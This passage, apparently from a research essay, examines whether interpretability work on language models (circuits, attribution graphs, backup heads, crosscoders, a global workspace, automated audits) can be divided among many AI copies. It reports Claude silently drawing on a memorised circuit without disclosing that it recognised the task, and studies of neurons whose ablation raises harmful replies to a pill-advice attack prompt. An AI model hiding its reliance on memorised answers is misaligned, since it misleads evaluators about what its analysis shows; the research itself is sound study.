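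Claude had also seen at least one of the answers in training. When the team asked it about the Mary and John circuit without giving it any data, it listed the heads by layer and number and described what each one does. GPT-5, the judge, also showed signs of remembering the circuit. During the analysis, Claude never mentioned that it recognised the task, and most of its descriptions avoided the published terms, so nobody would have noticed from the output alone that it knew the circuit. For a task about tracking which object is in which box, Claude could guess something close to the published algorithm without evidence.

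To test how much Claude relied on memory, the team mixed increasing amounts of scrambled data into its experimental results. Performance barely fell when the scrambled data made up a modest share of the mixture, but fell sharply when it made up more than 70 per cent, so Claude was using the evidence at least partly. The small early drop is ambiguous because Claude may have filled the gaps from memory or may have recognised the pattern despite the noise.

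### Swapping heads to test the groups

The team's alternative to comparing descriptions with the experts' is to test the groups on the network itself. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should leave the model's predictions nearly unchanged. A head has one set of weights that determines where it looks, called KQ, and another that determines what it writes, called OV. The team exchanged each set separately and measured how far the model's next-word probabilities moved, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. The distance between heads $h_1$ and $h_2$ is then

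$$\text{dist}(h_1,h_2) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\sqrt{\text{JSD}_{KQ}} + \sqrt{\text{JSD}_{OV}}\right)$$

A good grouping puts heads close to the others in their group and far from the rest. The standard measure of this is the silhouette score. If $a$ is a head's average distance to its own group and $b$ its average distance to the nearest other group, its score is

$$s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

Each head gets a score from −1 to 1, and the grouping's score is the average over all heads. The test needs no expert answer, but it does require comparing every pair of heads. The largest circuit has 64 heads and therefore 2,016 pairs, which a program can compare without any copy of a language model.

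| Task and model | Components | Expert groups | Random grouping | Expert grouping | Agents, average | Single pass, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, GPT-2 small | 18 heads | 6 | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| Indirect object, Pythia-160M | 14 heads | 7 | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Greater number, GPT-2 small | 8 heads, 4 MLPs | 2 | not scored | not scored | not scored | not scored |
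| Acronyms, GPT-2 small | 8 heads | 3 | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Coloured objects, GPT-2 medium | 27 heads | 3 | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Objects in boxes, LLaMA-7B | 64 heads | 4 | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

The automatic groupings are better than random ones but usually worse than the experts'. The gap is clearest for the largest circuit, objects in boxes, where the experts scored 0.17 and the agents' best run reached only −0.09. On coloured objects the experts barely beat the agents, and on acronyms the agents' best run scored 0.30, well above the experts' 0.16.

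The experiment can't show whether isolation caused the low grouping scores. Isolation is a plausible cause, because relations between components matter most at the grouping stage. But both systems studied components separately, and neither was compared with a version in which agents shared results before writing their descriptions, so nobody knows how much better the groups would have been with sharing. The low scores could equally come from poor descriptions, or from grouping heads by how their descriptions read instead of by what they do.

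The good scores are also hard to interpret. An agent that memorised the published circuit during training isn't working in isolation, because it already has an account of the whole circuit. Someone else had also drawn up the list of components, using tests on the whole model. The study does support the claim that a copy can often write a reasonable description of one head in a small, well-studied circuit without seeing what the other copies wrote.

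Even if the components were fully independent, the six circuits have only 143 in total, so dividing the work this way would occupy at most 143 copies. Using thousands of copies would take hundreds of circuits, and someone would have to choose the tasks.

### One graph for each prompt

Prompts, on the other hand, are unlimited. In March 2025 Anthropic published a method for analysing a model one prompt at a time and applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, its lightweight commercial model at the time. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) reports the results.

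The method starts with what Anthropic calls a replacement model, which replaces the original network's MLP neurons with 30 million features. The features come from a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder in which each feature can feed several later layers. For a given prompt, a program computes which features were active and how strongly each one influenced the others and the final answer. It records these in an attribution graph, with features as nodes and influences as edges, and prunes the weaker nodes and edges. A person then labels the remaining features by reading texts that activate them, and groups features with similar roles into supernodes.

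The best-known example is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with *Austin*. In the graph, features for Dallas drove features for Texas, which together with features for capitals drove the answer. The graph also contained a direct path from Dallas to Austin. To check the two-step path in the real model, the researchers suppressed the Texas features and turned on California features found with a matching prompt about Oakland. The model then answered *Sacramento*.

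Once the replacement model exists, each prompt's graph can be analysed separately. The researchers found that a practised reader can spot key mechanisms in under ten minutes and understand the overall picture within one to two hours, not counting follow-up experiments. Anthropic estimated that even prompts of only tens of words take a few hours, and thought longer ones might need AI assistance. At one to two hours each, a thousand prompts would take one person about six months to a year of full-time work.

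Much of that time would produce little. Lindsey and colleagues report satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even then they saw only a small fraction of the mechanisms at work, and they call their published cases a biased sample. The graphs also can't show why a name-mover head attends to *Mary* in the sentence about Mary and John, which is most of what Wang and colleagues' circuit explains. The method copies the original model's attention patterns and treats them as fixed, so it can trace only what the head carries forward from *Mary*.

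### Reading the graphs automatically

Because labelling and grouping take so much human time, several teams have tried to use language models for them. The simplest attempt is *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026), which studies Google's small Gemma 2 2B model. GPT-5 mini describes each feature in a graph from five texts that activate it and the words it promotes or suppresses. It then proposes supernodes from the descriptions of the 50 most influential features, assigns the remaining features in batches of 50, and merges or drops groups. Annotating a graph of about 80 features costs 3 to 6 cents, and one of about 585 costs 61 cents.

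Copies can write the descriptions in parallel. Grouping has to be done one batch at a time, because each batch may add a group that must be available for the next. For 585 features this takes 13 steps, too few to cause a significant delay.

The team compared the results with 15 graphs that people had annotated. Another model read a supernode's description and tried to pick which one of ten features belonged to it. It succeeded 67 per cent of the time with human groups and 81 per cent with automatic groups of similar size. On a test that used texts instead of features, both kinds of group scored 82 per cent. These scores measure whether a group is coherent and has a fitting name, but a coherent group can still be the wrong one for explaining the answer.

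The more direct test used 100 questions like the one about Dallas, half with a US state as the unspoken middle step and half with a country. The pipeline produced a supernode for that middle step in 97 of them. In two others it missed features that were present, and in the last the pruned graph contained no features for that step. Suppressing the supernodes made the right answer less likely, and amplifying them made it more likely. On arithmetic prompts, though, the labels were too coarse to show structure that researchers already knew about. The pipeline ignores each feature's layer, its position in the text and its connections to other features, all of which a human reader uses.

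The same team also ran the pipeline on 1,000 snippets of Wikipedia, had GPT-5.4 rate how interesting the graphs were, and read the top ten themselves. Annotation would have cost around $50, at about five cents a graph, and the search only makes sense at a low cost like this. Two of the ten graphs were worth reporting. In one, a sentence about a highway that "begins to follow the North" activated river features before any mention of water, apparently because the model was about to predict "Fork of the Flathead River". Two in a thousand is a much lower yield than a quarter, but nobody had picked these prompts for promise, and the 990 graphs that the researchers didn't read may hold more.

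*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) makes the jobs less independent in order to get better groups. It traces ordinary neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and describes each one by which words of the prompt drove it and which possible next words it pushed up or down. It then groups neurons that behave alike across a whole set of prompts. Each graph is still a separate job, but the grouping can't start until all the graphs are ready. A person also has to choose the number of groups, which was 64 for the questions about capitals.

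For eight groups that researchers had assembled by hand, the system's descriptions of what drives a group predicted the data about as well as an expert's (correlations of 0.77 and 0.78). Its descriptions of a group's effect on the output predicted the data better than the expert's (0.81 against 0.65). The comparison somewhat favours the system, because it kept the best of 20 attempts and a language model did the scoring.

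Pooling helped when the team studied a prompt that sometimes gets Llama to give dangerous advice about taking pills. They traced about 150 rewordings of it, some of which worked far more often than others, and grouped the neurons over the whole set. One group of 13 neurons had more influence in versions that worked less often, and switching it off raised the rate of harmful replies to the original prompt from 28 to 88 per cent. Another group, of 23 neurons, responded to the word "ridiculous", and doubling its activity raised the rate to 90 per cent. A copy with a single rewording could have found both groups active, but not that their influence varied with how often the attack worked.

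Birardi and Paulo (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, also group features using extra prompts, which are short and aimed at particular concepts. They checked their labels with 44,596 interventions that swapped one entity for another, and the labelled groups did better than both random groups and groups matched for influence.

### Does a circuit carry over?

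This work produces accounts of particular prompts. If each account held only for its own prompt, a million copies could produce a million accounts and people still couldn't predict what the model would do on a new prompt. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku chose a rhyme word before starting a line of verse, but they found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied, so a copy that studied one poem could have concluded either that the model plans its rhymes or that it doesn't.

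The circuit for Mary and John has been tested the most. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2024) adds "Mary was happy" between the two halves of the sentence. Both names now occur twice, so a procedure that drops repeated names should have nothing left to output. The paper also tests a version with three mentions of *Mary*. The scores below are the average lead of *Mary* over *John*. A lead of 2.1 means the model prefers *Mary* about 89 per cent of the time.

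| Prompt | Whole model | Circuit alone |
|---|---|---|
| *John* twice, *Mary* once | 3.48 | 3.12 |
| Both names twice | 2.12 | 2.72 |
| *John* twice, *Mary* three times | 1.23 | 3.17 |

The circuit did well on prompts where its supposed algorithm should fail, and it did better than the full model. Nainani and colleagues traced this result to how the circuit was tested. To run the circuit alone, researchers ablate every path outside it, which leaves the second *John* as the only word that reaches the duplicate-token heads and so reveals the answer. When the team searched for new circuits on the altered prompts, they found all the original heads and most of the original connections (92 and 85 per cent), plus extra connections from the added words. The three-step description of the circuit therefore did not carry over well to these prompts, although its parts did.

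Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, went further and traced a separate circuit for every prompt. Their method follows the signals that make each attention head attend where it does, which attribution graphs leave out. The circuits fell into clusters that depended heavily on the order of the names in GPT-2 and on smaller changes of wording in Pythia-160M. Heads received different signals in different clusters, so the model identified the right name in different ways. Versions of the task in four languages shared components, but the signals were often specific to one language. Copies that each took one prompt could therefore agree that a certain head moves names but give different, correct explanations of how it finds them.

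Circuits with different connections sometimes implement the same mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) used a copying task, in which the model sees a sequence of tokens, then the start of it again, and has to continue it. They ran ACDC on five models with common tokens, rare tokens and mixtures, three times for each condition, and got 75 circuits. Judged by their connections, the circuits looked specialised for common or rare tokens. But connections that appeared only in the rare-token circuits also helped with common tokens, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most conditions recovered at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance. Even repeated runs under the same condition gave different circuits. The team's methods did detect a real difference in small networks trained to follow two separate rules, so they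 were capable of finding one.

Whether a circuit seems to carry over also depends on how strictly researchers test it. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of each component in the circuit. When Bayat Makou and colleagues kept only the connections that ACDC selected, accuracy was up to 85 percentage points lower.

Reuse on another task is a harder test of a circuit. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) found substantial overlap between the Mary and John circuit and one for picking the colour of an object from a list, which calls for a similar strategy. Preliminary work on less similar tasks, such as naming a country's capital, found almost no overlap. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) tested circuits that distinguish living things from objects. They mostly kept working when either the sentences or the expected answers changed,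 but often failed when both changed, even when the full model could still do the task.

A shared component may also do different things in different tasks. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) describes a head in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct that promotes words related to cities when the task is to name a country's capital, whether the prompt gives examples or instructions. When the task is to name a product's maker, the same head promotes words related to companies. A copy that studied only one of these tasks would give the head a label that fits every wording of that task but is wrong for the other.

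Li and Subramani measured how much circuits for the same task overlap across examples, which depended on the size of the components. They took the top-scoring tenth of components as the circuit for each of 1,000 examples of a task, then measured the share of each circuit made up of components that appeared in at least half of the examples' circuits. When the components were attention heads and whole MLP blocks, this share was typically 89 per cent, but the circuits were hardly specific to their tasks. Ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points more than ablating another task's. When the components were single neurons, the circuits were task-specific, with a gap of 29 points, but the recurring share fell to 4 per cent. Sparse autoencoder features in Gemma 2 2B gave results similar to those for neurons.

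If 1,000 copies each traced a different addition problem and listed the heads and MLP blocks involved, their lists would largely agree but show little specific to addition. Lists of neurons would have very little in common, but the copying experiment suggests that different lists can represent the same computation. Comparing the lists wouldn't settle whether the computations differed. Someone would have to run each circuit on the other copies' problems, which takes 999,000 tests for 1,000 circuits. A program can do that, but only after every copy has finished.

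## Mechanisms spread across layers or across the whole network

Most circuit tests switch off one component at a time, which can mislead when components can replace one another. Suppose heads A and B each write a record that *Quill* follows *Nora*, and a later neuron is fully active if it receives at least one of these records. The model still predicts *Quill* when either head is switched off and fails only when both are. If one AI instance tests A and another tests B, each will report that its head has no effect, and someone who reads both reports will conclude that neither head matters.

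Let $f(11)$ be the model's output with both heads on, $f(10)$ the output with only A on, $f(01)$ with only B on, and $f(00)$ with neither. The interaction term is

$$I = f(11) - f(10) - f(01) + f(00)$$

The table gives its value for three cases, where an output of 1 means the model predicts *Quill* and 0 means it doesn't.

| | Either head is enough | Both heads are needed | Each head adds half |
|---|---|---|---|
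| Both on | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Only A on | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Only B on | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Neither on | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Loss that each copy reports | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Sum of the two reports | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Interaction term | −1 | +1 | 0 |

Removing both heads always lowers $f$ by 1. The sum of the two copies' reported effects differs from this by exactly the interaction term $I$, so $I$ is the error a merge step makes if it adds up their findings. When both heads are needed, the copies together assign 200 per cent of the credit, but they do at least notice the heads. When either head is enough, they assign no credit. Neither copy can work out $I$ from its own experiments, because measuring $f(00)$ means ablating the other copy's head as well.

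### Backup heads and self-repair

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran into this problem while trying to automate ablation. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) compares two measures of each layer's importance in a language model with 7 billion weights, using 1,209 factual prompts. A layer's direct effect is how much its own output raises the score of the predicted word while everything else stays fixed. Its total effect is how far that score falls when researchers ablate the layer and let later layers react.

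The total effect of ablating a layer should be at least as large as the layer's direct effect, because an ablation can also disrupt later layers that use the missing output, but for most layers it was smaller. After McGrath and colleagues ablated an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more, and late MLP layers, which normally lower the predicted word's score, lowered it less. Around the middle of the network, these changes made up for about 70 per cent of the drop in that score. McGrath and colleagues warned that a program that ranks layers by ablation will therefore rank them wrongly, and that the more important components may be the ones that ablation affects least.

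In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) found the same thing for single attention heads on ordinary text, in models of several sizes and families. For example, if a head directly adds 0.5 to the score of the right word, and ablating it lowers that score by only 0.2, the rest of the network has made up 0.3. The repair was usually incomplete and varied a great deal from one token to the next, and sometimes the model did better without the head. Perhaps 30 per cent of the repair came from the step that rescales the residual stream before the model scores possible next words. This step amplifies whatever remains when a head's output is missing. Rushing and Nanda doubted that self-repair had any single explanation.

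These experiments suggest that a copy ablating one head could find the head's backups without help from other copies, by comparing the direct and total effects and recording how every later component changed during the same run. But a copy assigned to a backup can't find the original head this way, since it has no reason to ablate that head. For heads A and B, there is no change to record, because each writes the same thing whether or not the other is ablated.

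In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) made more recent measurements on the circuit for Mary and John. When they removed the three name-mover heads that normally write *Mary* into the prediction, the lead of *Mary* over *John* fell only from 2.57 to 2.29, because eight backup heads raised their combined direct contribution from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the three heads and the eight backups together caused 1.9 times the sum of their individual effects.

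The same team proves that a perfectly dormant backup can match an irrelevant component on every measurement of that component in the intact model, including its activation and the effect of ablating it alone. Even a more careful or more capable copy could not tell the two apart from these measurements. To distinguish them, a copy has to remove something else from the model before testing its own component.

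Gong and colleagues' method does this for every candidate head. It measures the effect of ablating the head in the intact model and again with the three name movers removed, then ranks heads by how much the effect grew. It ranked a documented backup above one of the other heads about 94 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for ordinary ablation and 50 per cent for guessing. Some heads near the top of the ranking had not been documented as backups, partly because only eight of the 141 candidates had been.

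This work divides well because 141 copies could each test one head, but someone has to know which three heads to remove. When the team removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the ranking did worse than guessing, at 40 per cent. The ranking was also much less informative about other mechanisms. It agreed with a direct measurement of repair in eleven of twelve further tests, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

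### Counterweights instead of backups

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, October 2026) disputes the idea that a "backup" component switches on when another fails. The researchers gave four chat models statements to judge true or false. In each model, one or two core neurons accounted for 53 to 57 per cent of the verdict. The researchers turned down the signal that distinguishes true from false in steps, then reversed it, rather than deleting these neurons. Along the way, they measured how much each of 81 later components contributed to the right verdict.

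If a component switches on only when the signal is lost, its contribution should stay flat and then jump. For most components it changed steadily:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

Here $\lambda$ is the strength of the signal, from 1 in the intact model to −1 when fully reversed, $E_r$ is the contribution of component $r$, $\text{own}_r$ is the part independent of the core neurons, and $\gamma_r$ is a fixed number. If $\gamma_r$ is negative, the component is a counterweight. It opposes the core neurons all the time, and an ablation removes that opposition. Of the 81 components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. In the Mary and John circuit, seven of the ten heads the intervention could reach fitted the equation, and all seven were counterweights.

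A counterweight can look like a component that does nothing. Suppose a core neuron adds 2 to the score, and a later neuron adds 1 but subtracts half of whatever the core neuron adds. The intact score is 2 + 1 − 1 = 2. The score is still 2 without the later neuron, so the copy that removes it reports no effect. The score is 1 without the core neuron, so the copy that removes that one reports that it adds 1, when it adds 2. Without either neuron, the score is 0. The interaction term is 2 − 2 − 1 + 0 = −1, the same as for the two redundant heads, although the later neuron follows one rule throughout.

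This account would make dependence easier to manage, because the size of a counterweight's response is partly predictable from the weights. Ahmad and colleagues measured how closely the core neurons' output direction matched each component's input weights. Ranking the components by this match gave much the same order as ranking them by the size of $\gamma_r$ (a correlation of 0.73). A program could therefore attach a list of likely counterweights to each copy's briefing. However, the match doesn't indicate whether a component opposes or reinforces the core, and it covers only direct connections.

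The evidence is also narrow, covering one verdict task and one well-known circuit. For the verdict task, the researchers chose components whose output promotes or suppresses words for truth and falsity. The straight line predicted held-out intermediate settings but failed when the team pushed the signal beyond its natural range. Gong and colleagues' result holds on either account, because an instance that tests one component in the intact model can't tell whether the component has no effect or has one that other components cancel.

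### Features that span several layers

A single feature can also appear in many layers. Each layer adds to the residual stream instead of replacing it, so a surname feature that layer 4 writes at *Quill* may still be there in layer 32. If researchers train a separate sparse autoencoder on each layer, the feature can get up to 29 dictionary entries, and a different copy will label each one. This wastes effort and makes the finished catalogue misleading, because a reader could see 29 surname features where the network has one. A program can match some duplicates by comparing their directions, but it may miss others because a network can represent the same thing by different directions in different layers.

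Other features build up gradually, as a model's refusal of harmful requests might. Suppose that each of 25 layers adds 0.4 to a refusal signal when a request is harmful, and that each layer's output typically varies at random by 1. A copy that studied one layer's contribution could tell harmful requests from harmless ones only 58 per cent of the time. Adding the 25 contributions gives a signal of 10 and a random variation of 5, which raises the accuracy to 84 per cent. A copy that read the residual stream after the last of these layers would see the total, but wouldn't learn how it arose.

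A crosscoder is a relative of the sparse autoencoder that reads several layers at once. In the notation used for the sparse autoencoder, it computes one list of feature strengths $z$ for each token, from the activations $h_1, \dots, h_L$ of all $L$ layers, and rebuilds every layer from that one list:

$$z = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{\ell} E_\ell h_\ell + b\Big), \qquad \hat h_\ell = D_\ell z$$

$E_\ell$ holds the weights that read layer $\ell$, $b$ is a list of constants, ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and $D_\ell$ holds the directions that the features write in layer $\ell$. Training penalises reconstruction errors in all layers together, plus the total size of the features' contributions. The surname feature needs only one entry, with its own direction in each layer, and the lengths of those directions show where the feature is strong. The encoder also adds up weak evidence across layers,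 so it can detect the gradual refusal signal.

The cross-layer transcoder, which Anthropic's replacement model uses, imitates computation instead of just describing activations. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and helps to produce the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

$$\hat m_\ell = \sum_{k \le \ell} D_{k\to\ell}\, z_k$$

Here $\hat m_\ell$ is the imitated output of layer $\ell$'s MLP, and $z_k$ lists the strengths of features that read layer $k$. If the original network amplifies a surname signal a little in each of layers 5 to 9, one feature that reads layer 5 can write all five contributions.

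But the transcoder can produce the right outputs without taking the same steps as the network, so an experiment on layer 7 might change the real model in ways the transcoder doesn't predict. The backups for *Mary* are attention heads, and the transcoder, like attribution graphs, doesn't explain where attention heads look, so it misses most of how they work. Both tools also leave an error, the difference between the real activations and the reconstructed ones. Researchers can add the error back to keep the model's output correct, but the error has no label, and a mechanism that sits mostly in it won't appear on the list. Both tools are also trained on the intact model, so a dormant backup leaves almost no trace in their training data.

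Crosscoders and cross-layer transcoders restore a good deal of independence to labelling, but they move the joint work into training. One training job has to process every layer's activations together before any copy can begin labelling. Many chips can share that job, though they have to exchange results after each small adjustment to the weights. The job is also bigger than training a separate transcoder for each layer. For a 32-layer model, a cross-layer transcoder needs 528 blocks of writing directions, one for each pair of a reading layer and a layer it writes to, while separate transcoders would need 32 in total.

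This can be worthwhile, since researchers only have to do the training once and can then give out millions of entries. But the training run determines how the parts of a mechanism are grouped, and if the grouping is wrong, every copy inherits a mistake that, like feature absorption, it can't detect from its own entry.

### A pattern that belongs to the whole model

A mechanism is emergent, relative to some division of a network into parts, if complete and correct reports on each part studied alone would not be enough to determine whether the mechanism exists. This definition is stricter, and more useful here, than the common use of "emergent" to mean only "complicated". Under it, the dormant backup is emergent relative to single heads but not relative to groups that contain both the backup and the heads it replaces, so whether copies can find it depends on which heads each copy is given to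 study.

A finding that Anthropic published in July 2026 is a good test. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) reports that Claude models keep a small set of representations that many parts of the network read and write. The researchers call this set a workspace, after a neuroscience theory that the brain makes some information widely available while most of its processing happens separately. They take no position on whether the models have experiences.

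They started from a question about the model's output, which was what an activation would tend to make the model say, now or later. For each layer $\ell$ they computed

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

The matrix $J_\ell$ describes how a small change to the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and token $t$ alters the final residual stream at the same or a later token $t'$, averaged over tokens and a thousand prompts. Averaging removes effects that depend on one text. Multiplying $J_\ell$ by the weights that turn the final residual stream into word scores gives a direction in layer $\ell$ for each word in the model's vocabulary. The workspace consists of activations that are sums of a few of these directions, typically up to 25.

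In one experiment, the team told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. *Soccer* was prominent in the workspace before the model answered. When they replaced the *Soccer* direction with the *Rugby* direction, the model answered *Rugby*. In another experiment, the team told the model to work out 3² − 2 while copying out an unrelated sentence, and *nine* and then *seven* appeared in successive layers.

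To check that the workspace was special, the researchers split the model's representation of a concept into the part inside the workspace and the rest. The inside part accounted for only 6 to 7 per cent of the variance. But swapping it for another concept's put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent when they swapped the rest. When the researchers suppressed the workspace's strongest contents, the model could still classify sentiment and answer multiple-choice questions, but its accuracy on questions that need an unstated intermediate step fell close to zero under the heaviest suppression.

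The workspace operates from a little over a third of the way through the model to shortly before the end. Within that range, the next MLP layer amplified word directions up to about ten times as strongly as random ones, but did not amplify the output directions of ordinary neurons in this way. A small group of attention heads also copied word directions faithfully from one token to later ones. When the team injected a concept into the model's activations, the model reported it in 54 per cent of trials. After they ablated those heads, it did so in 9 per cent. Ablating the same number of random heads did not cause a similar drop.

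### Could separate copies have found it?

Once the method existed, AI copies could have done most of the computing. Each prompt contributes one term to the average $J_\ell$, so a program can process the thousand prompts in any order and add up the results. A different copy can test each word's direction, since a single swap of *Soccer* for *Rugby* is a complete experiment. A copy assigned one sparse autoencoder feature could measure how strongly the next layer amplifies it. Most features would be ordinary, and a program that collected the measurements would identify the small minority that were not.

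A normal briefing for labelling would ask which texts activate a feature, but wouldn't ask about amplification. The workspace is therefore emergent relative to a catalogue of labels, because two models with the same labels could differ in whether their word-like features reach many later components. A catalogue that also recorded amplification, layer range and effects on what the model reports would contain much of the evidence for the workspace, but somebody would have to think of recording those things.

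There is some evidence for this in the field's history. Gurnee and colleagues list earlier findings that they interpret as partial observations of the same structure. One group read the unspoken middle step of a two-step question out of a model's middle layers. Another found that representations in those layers settle sharply on one interpretation of a mixed input. Others found that a few heads carry information about the current task from one token to another. Separate teams made these discoveries with different methods, as separate AI instances might, and it took a hypothesis from neuroscience to connect them.

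The workspace's limited capacity would be even harder to detect from single features. When the model read a long list of unrelated words, only about six of them were present in the workspace at any comma. When the list changed from animals to colours, the animals disappeared within a few words. A copy responsible for *shark* would see its feature stop activating, but couldn't tell that colours had displaced it unless it also watched the colours.

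The discovery also went through several rounds of revision. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) describe exchanges with Jack Lindsey of Anthropic in May and June, during which the Anthropic report changed partly in response to their questions. More AI instances might have shortened the experiments between rounds, but they would not have removed the need for the rounds.

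The method finds only concepts with single-token names, and it doesn't show how the model connects them. It might list *spider*, *legs* and *eight*, for example, but not how they are related. Some readouts make no sense to the researchers. The early layers may lack a workspace, or the method may fail there. Anthropic ran the main tests on its own models, mostly Sonnet 4.5, although the team confirmed key results on two others. The swap and ablation experiments make it unlikely that the whole pattern is an artefact, but its exact extent is still unclear.

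### The complex-systems objection

Some critics think the problem goes beyond a few backup components and shared representations. Hendrycks and Hiscott argue in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (May 2025) that large models are complex systems, with countless weak, nonlinear connections among huge numbers of components. Meteorologists don't predict the weather by tracing molecules, and psychologists don't explain a decision by adding up neurons. On this view, studying the parts in finer detail is the wrong approach, even with a million AI copies doing it.

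Part of their argument is that if a paragraph could capture what a leading model does, a far simpler model should have been able to do the same job. The model's weights take up terabytes, and people want an explanation short enough to hold in mind. Such an explanation has to leave out exceptions, which may well include the model's dangerous behaviour.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also cite disappointing results from past interpretability research. One technique for highlighting the parts of an image that matter to a classifier gave nearly the same pictures after researchers randomised some of the classifier's layers. A months-long analysis of a 70-billion-weight model found components for one task, but those components did worse when the format of the task changed slightly. Google DeepMind cut back its work on sparse autoencoders after the autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting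 harmful intent. Hendrycks and Hiscott add that models often keep most of their behaviour when researchers remove whole layers, which suggests to them that organisation matters more than any component. They prefer the top-down approach of representation engineering, which finds patterns of activity across many neurons for traits such as honesty and then strengthens or weakens those patterns.

One answer is that the degree of tangle in networks is an empirical question, and some measurements have found less of it than the analogy suggests. McGrath and colleagues found that language model layers are "relatively loosely coupled", in that ablating one attention layer changed only a few later ones. Ahmad and colleagues traced more than half of a verdict to one or two neurons. "Countless weak connections" describes these cases poorly, but neither result shows that the same holds for a model deciding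 whether to deceive someone.

Networks also differ from the weather in that researchers can record every activation, repeat any run exactly, and change one number to see what follows. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, go further and argue that networks contain implicit explanations, which researchers can extract. Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt this assumption. It has more support for circuits that researchers have tested by intervention than for networks as a whole.

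The compression argument is a strong objection to an explanation that one person must remember, but a weaker one to a catalogue that a program can search, because thousands of AI copies could write and consult a catalogue far longer than any person could read. Such a catalogue still doesn't solve the problem, because someone who wants to know whether a model is safe needs a short answer and an account of what the search left out.

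A more radical form of the objection holds that the quickest way to predict some systems is to run them. Forum writers who take this view doubt that studying the internals of an advanced AI could beat careful testing, though they accept that coarser models might help. Defenders reply that the field already works mostly with features and circuits, which are coarser than single neurons, and can move to larger units if those give better predictions. The workspace is consistent with both views. The researchers found it by starting at a high level, asking what the model could report, and then confirmed it in the weights of particular layers and heads.

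The weather comparison also gives reasons both for and against dividing the work. Forecasting programs split the atmosphere into cells and share them among thousands of processors. The processors work at the same time but not independently, because they exchange data with their neighbours at every step.

### Keeping the work parallel

Researchers could give AI copies overlapping groups of components instead of single components. For GPT-2 small, they could divide the 144 attention heads into 24 blocks of six and assign every possible pair of blocks to a copy. Any two heads would then be in at least one copy's group. Assigning every combination of three or four blocks would do the same for any three or four heads.

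| Heads sure to meet in one group | Copies needed | Heads per copy | Times each head is studied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 144 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 276 | 12 | 23 |
| 3 | 2,024 | 18 | 253 |
| 4 | 10,626 | 24 | 1,771 |

The copies don't have to wait for one another, but they repeat much of the work. To reproduce Gong and colleagues' test, a copy needs all three name movers and a backup, which only the last row guarantees. Smaller groups might still show part of the effect, because the backups' response grew as the team removed more name movers. For the 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, a similar design with 200 neurons per copy would guarantee that some copy gets both neurons in every pair, but each neuron would be studied 3,071 times. At two minutes a neuron, 1,000 copies would need about three and a half years, compared with about ten hours to study each neuron once.

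Detecting groups that nobody suspects takes less compute with random removal. Each run independently ablates a random tenth of the heads, and a program then fits one statistical model to all the results. About one run in a thousand would remove all three name movers, so 100,000 runs would include about 100 such cases. Many of the other removals would damage unrelated computation, however, making the effect harder to detect. The chance of removing a whole group also falls tenfold with each additional head in it.

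A program can also choose the groups by using the weights, or the changes that follow an ablation, to filter for likely partners, as it could for pairs of neurons. This keeps the groups small, but no instance is assigned a partner that the filter misses.

None of these designs would have led a copy to the workspace, because its thousands of members are grouped by how they relate to the rest of the model. To find such patterns, some copies would need a question about the whole network, such as which directions the later layers amplify most, instead of a list of parts. These copies would need activations from every layer, which takes more computing power than using a single neuron's record. The larger constraint is coming up with enough different questions, since copies that choose their own tend to choose similar ones.

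## Auditing a model one behaviour at a time

An audit tests the whole model's behaviour, for example whether it lies under pressure or flatters its users. An AI instance that tests for flattery runs the complete network, including its backup heads and cross-layer features, so it doesn't need to know which components produce the result. The work divides by behaviour instead of by component, so someone has to supply a list of behaviours to test.

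### How an automated audit runs

Someone first lists concerns about the model's behaviour. For each one, an agent called the auditor invents a scenario and plays it out with the model, acting as the user and as any tools the model calls. A second AI, the judge, reads and scores the conversation. A program then collects the scores and the worst conversations into a report.

Anthropic's open-source tool Petri (Parallel Exploration Tool for Risky Interactions) automates most of these steps, from simulating the scenario to a first analysis of the transcripts. A researcher can use it to test a hunch about a model in minutes.

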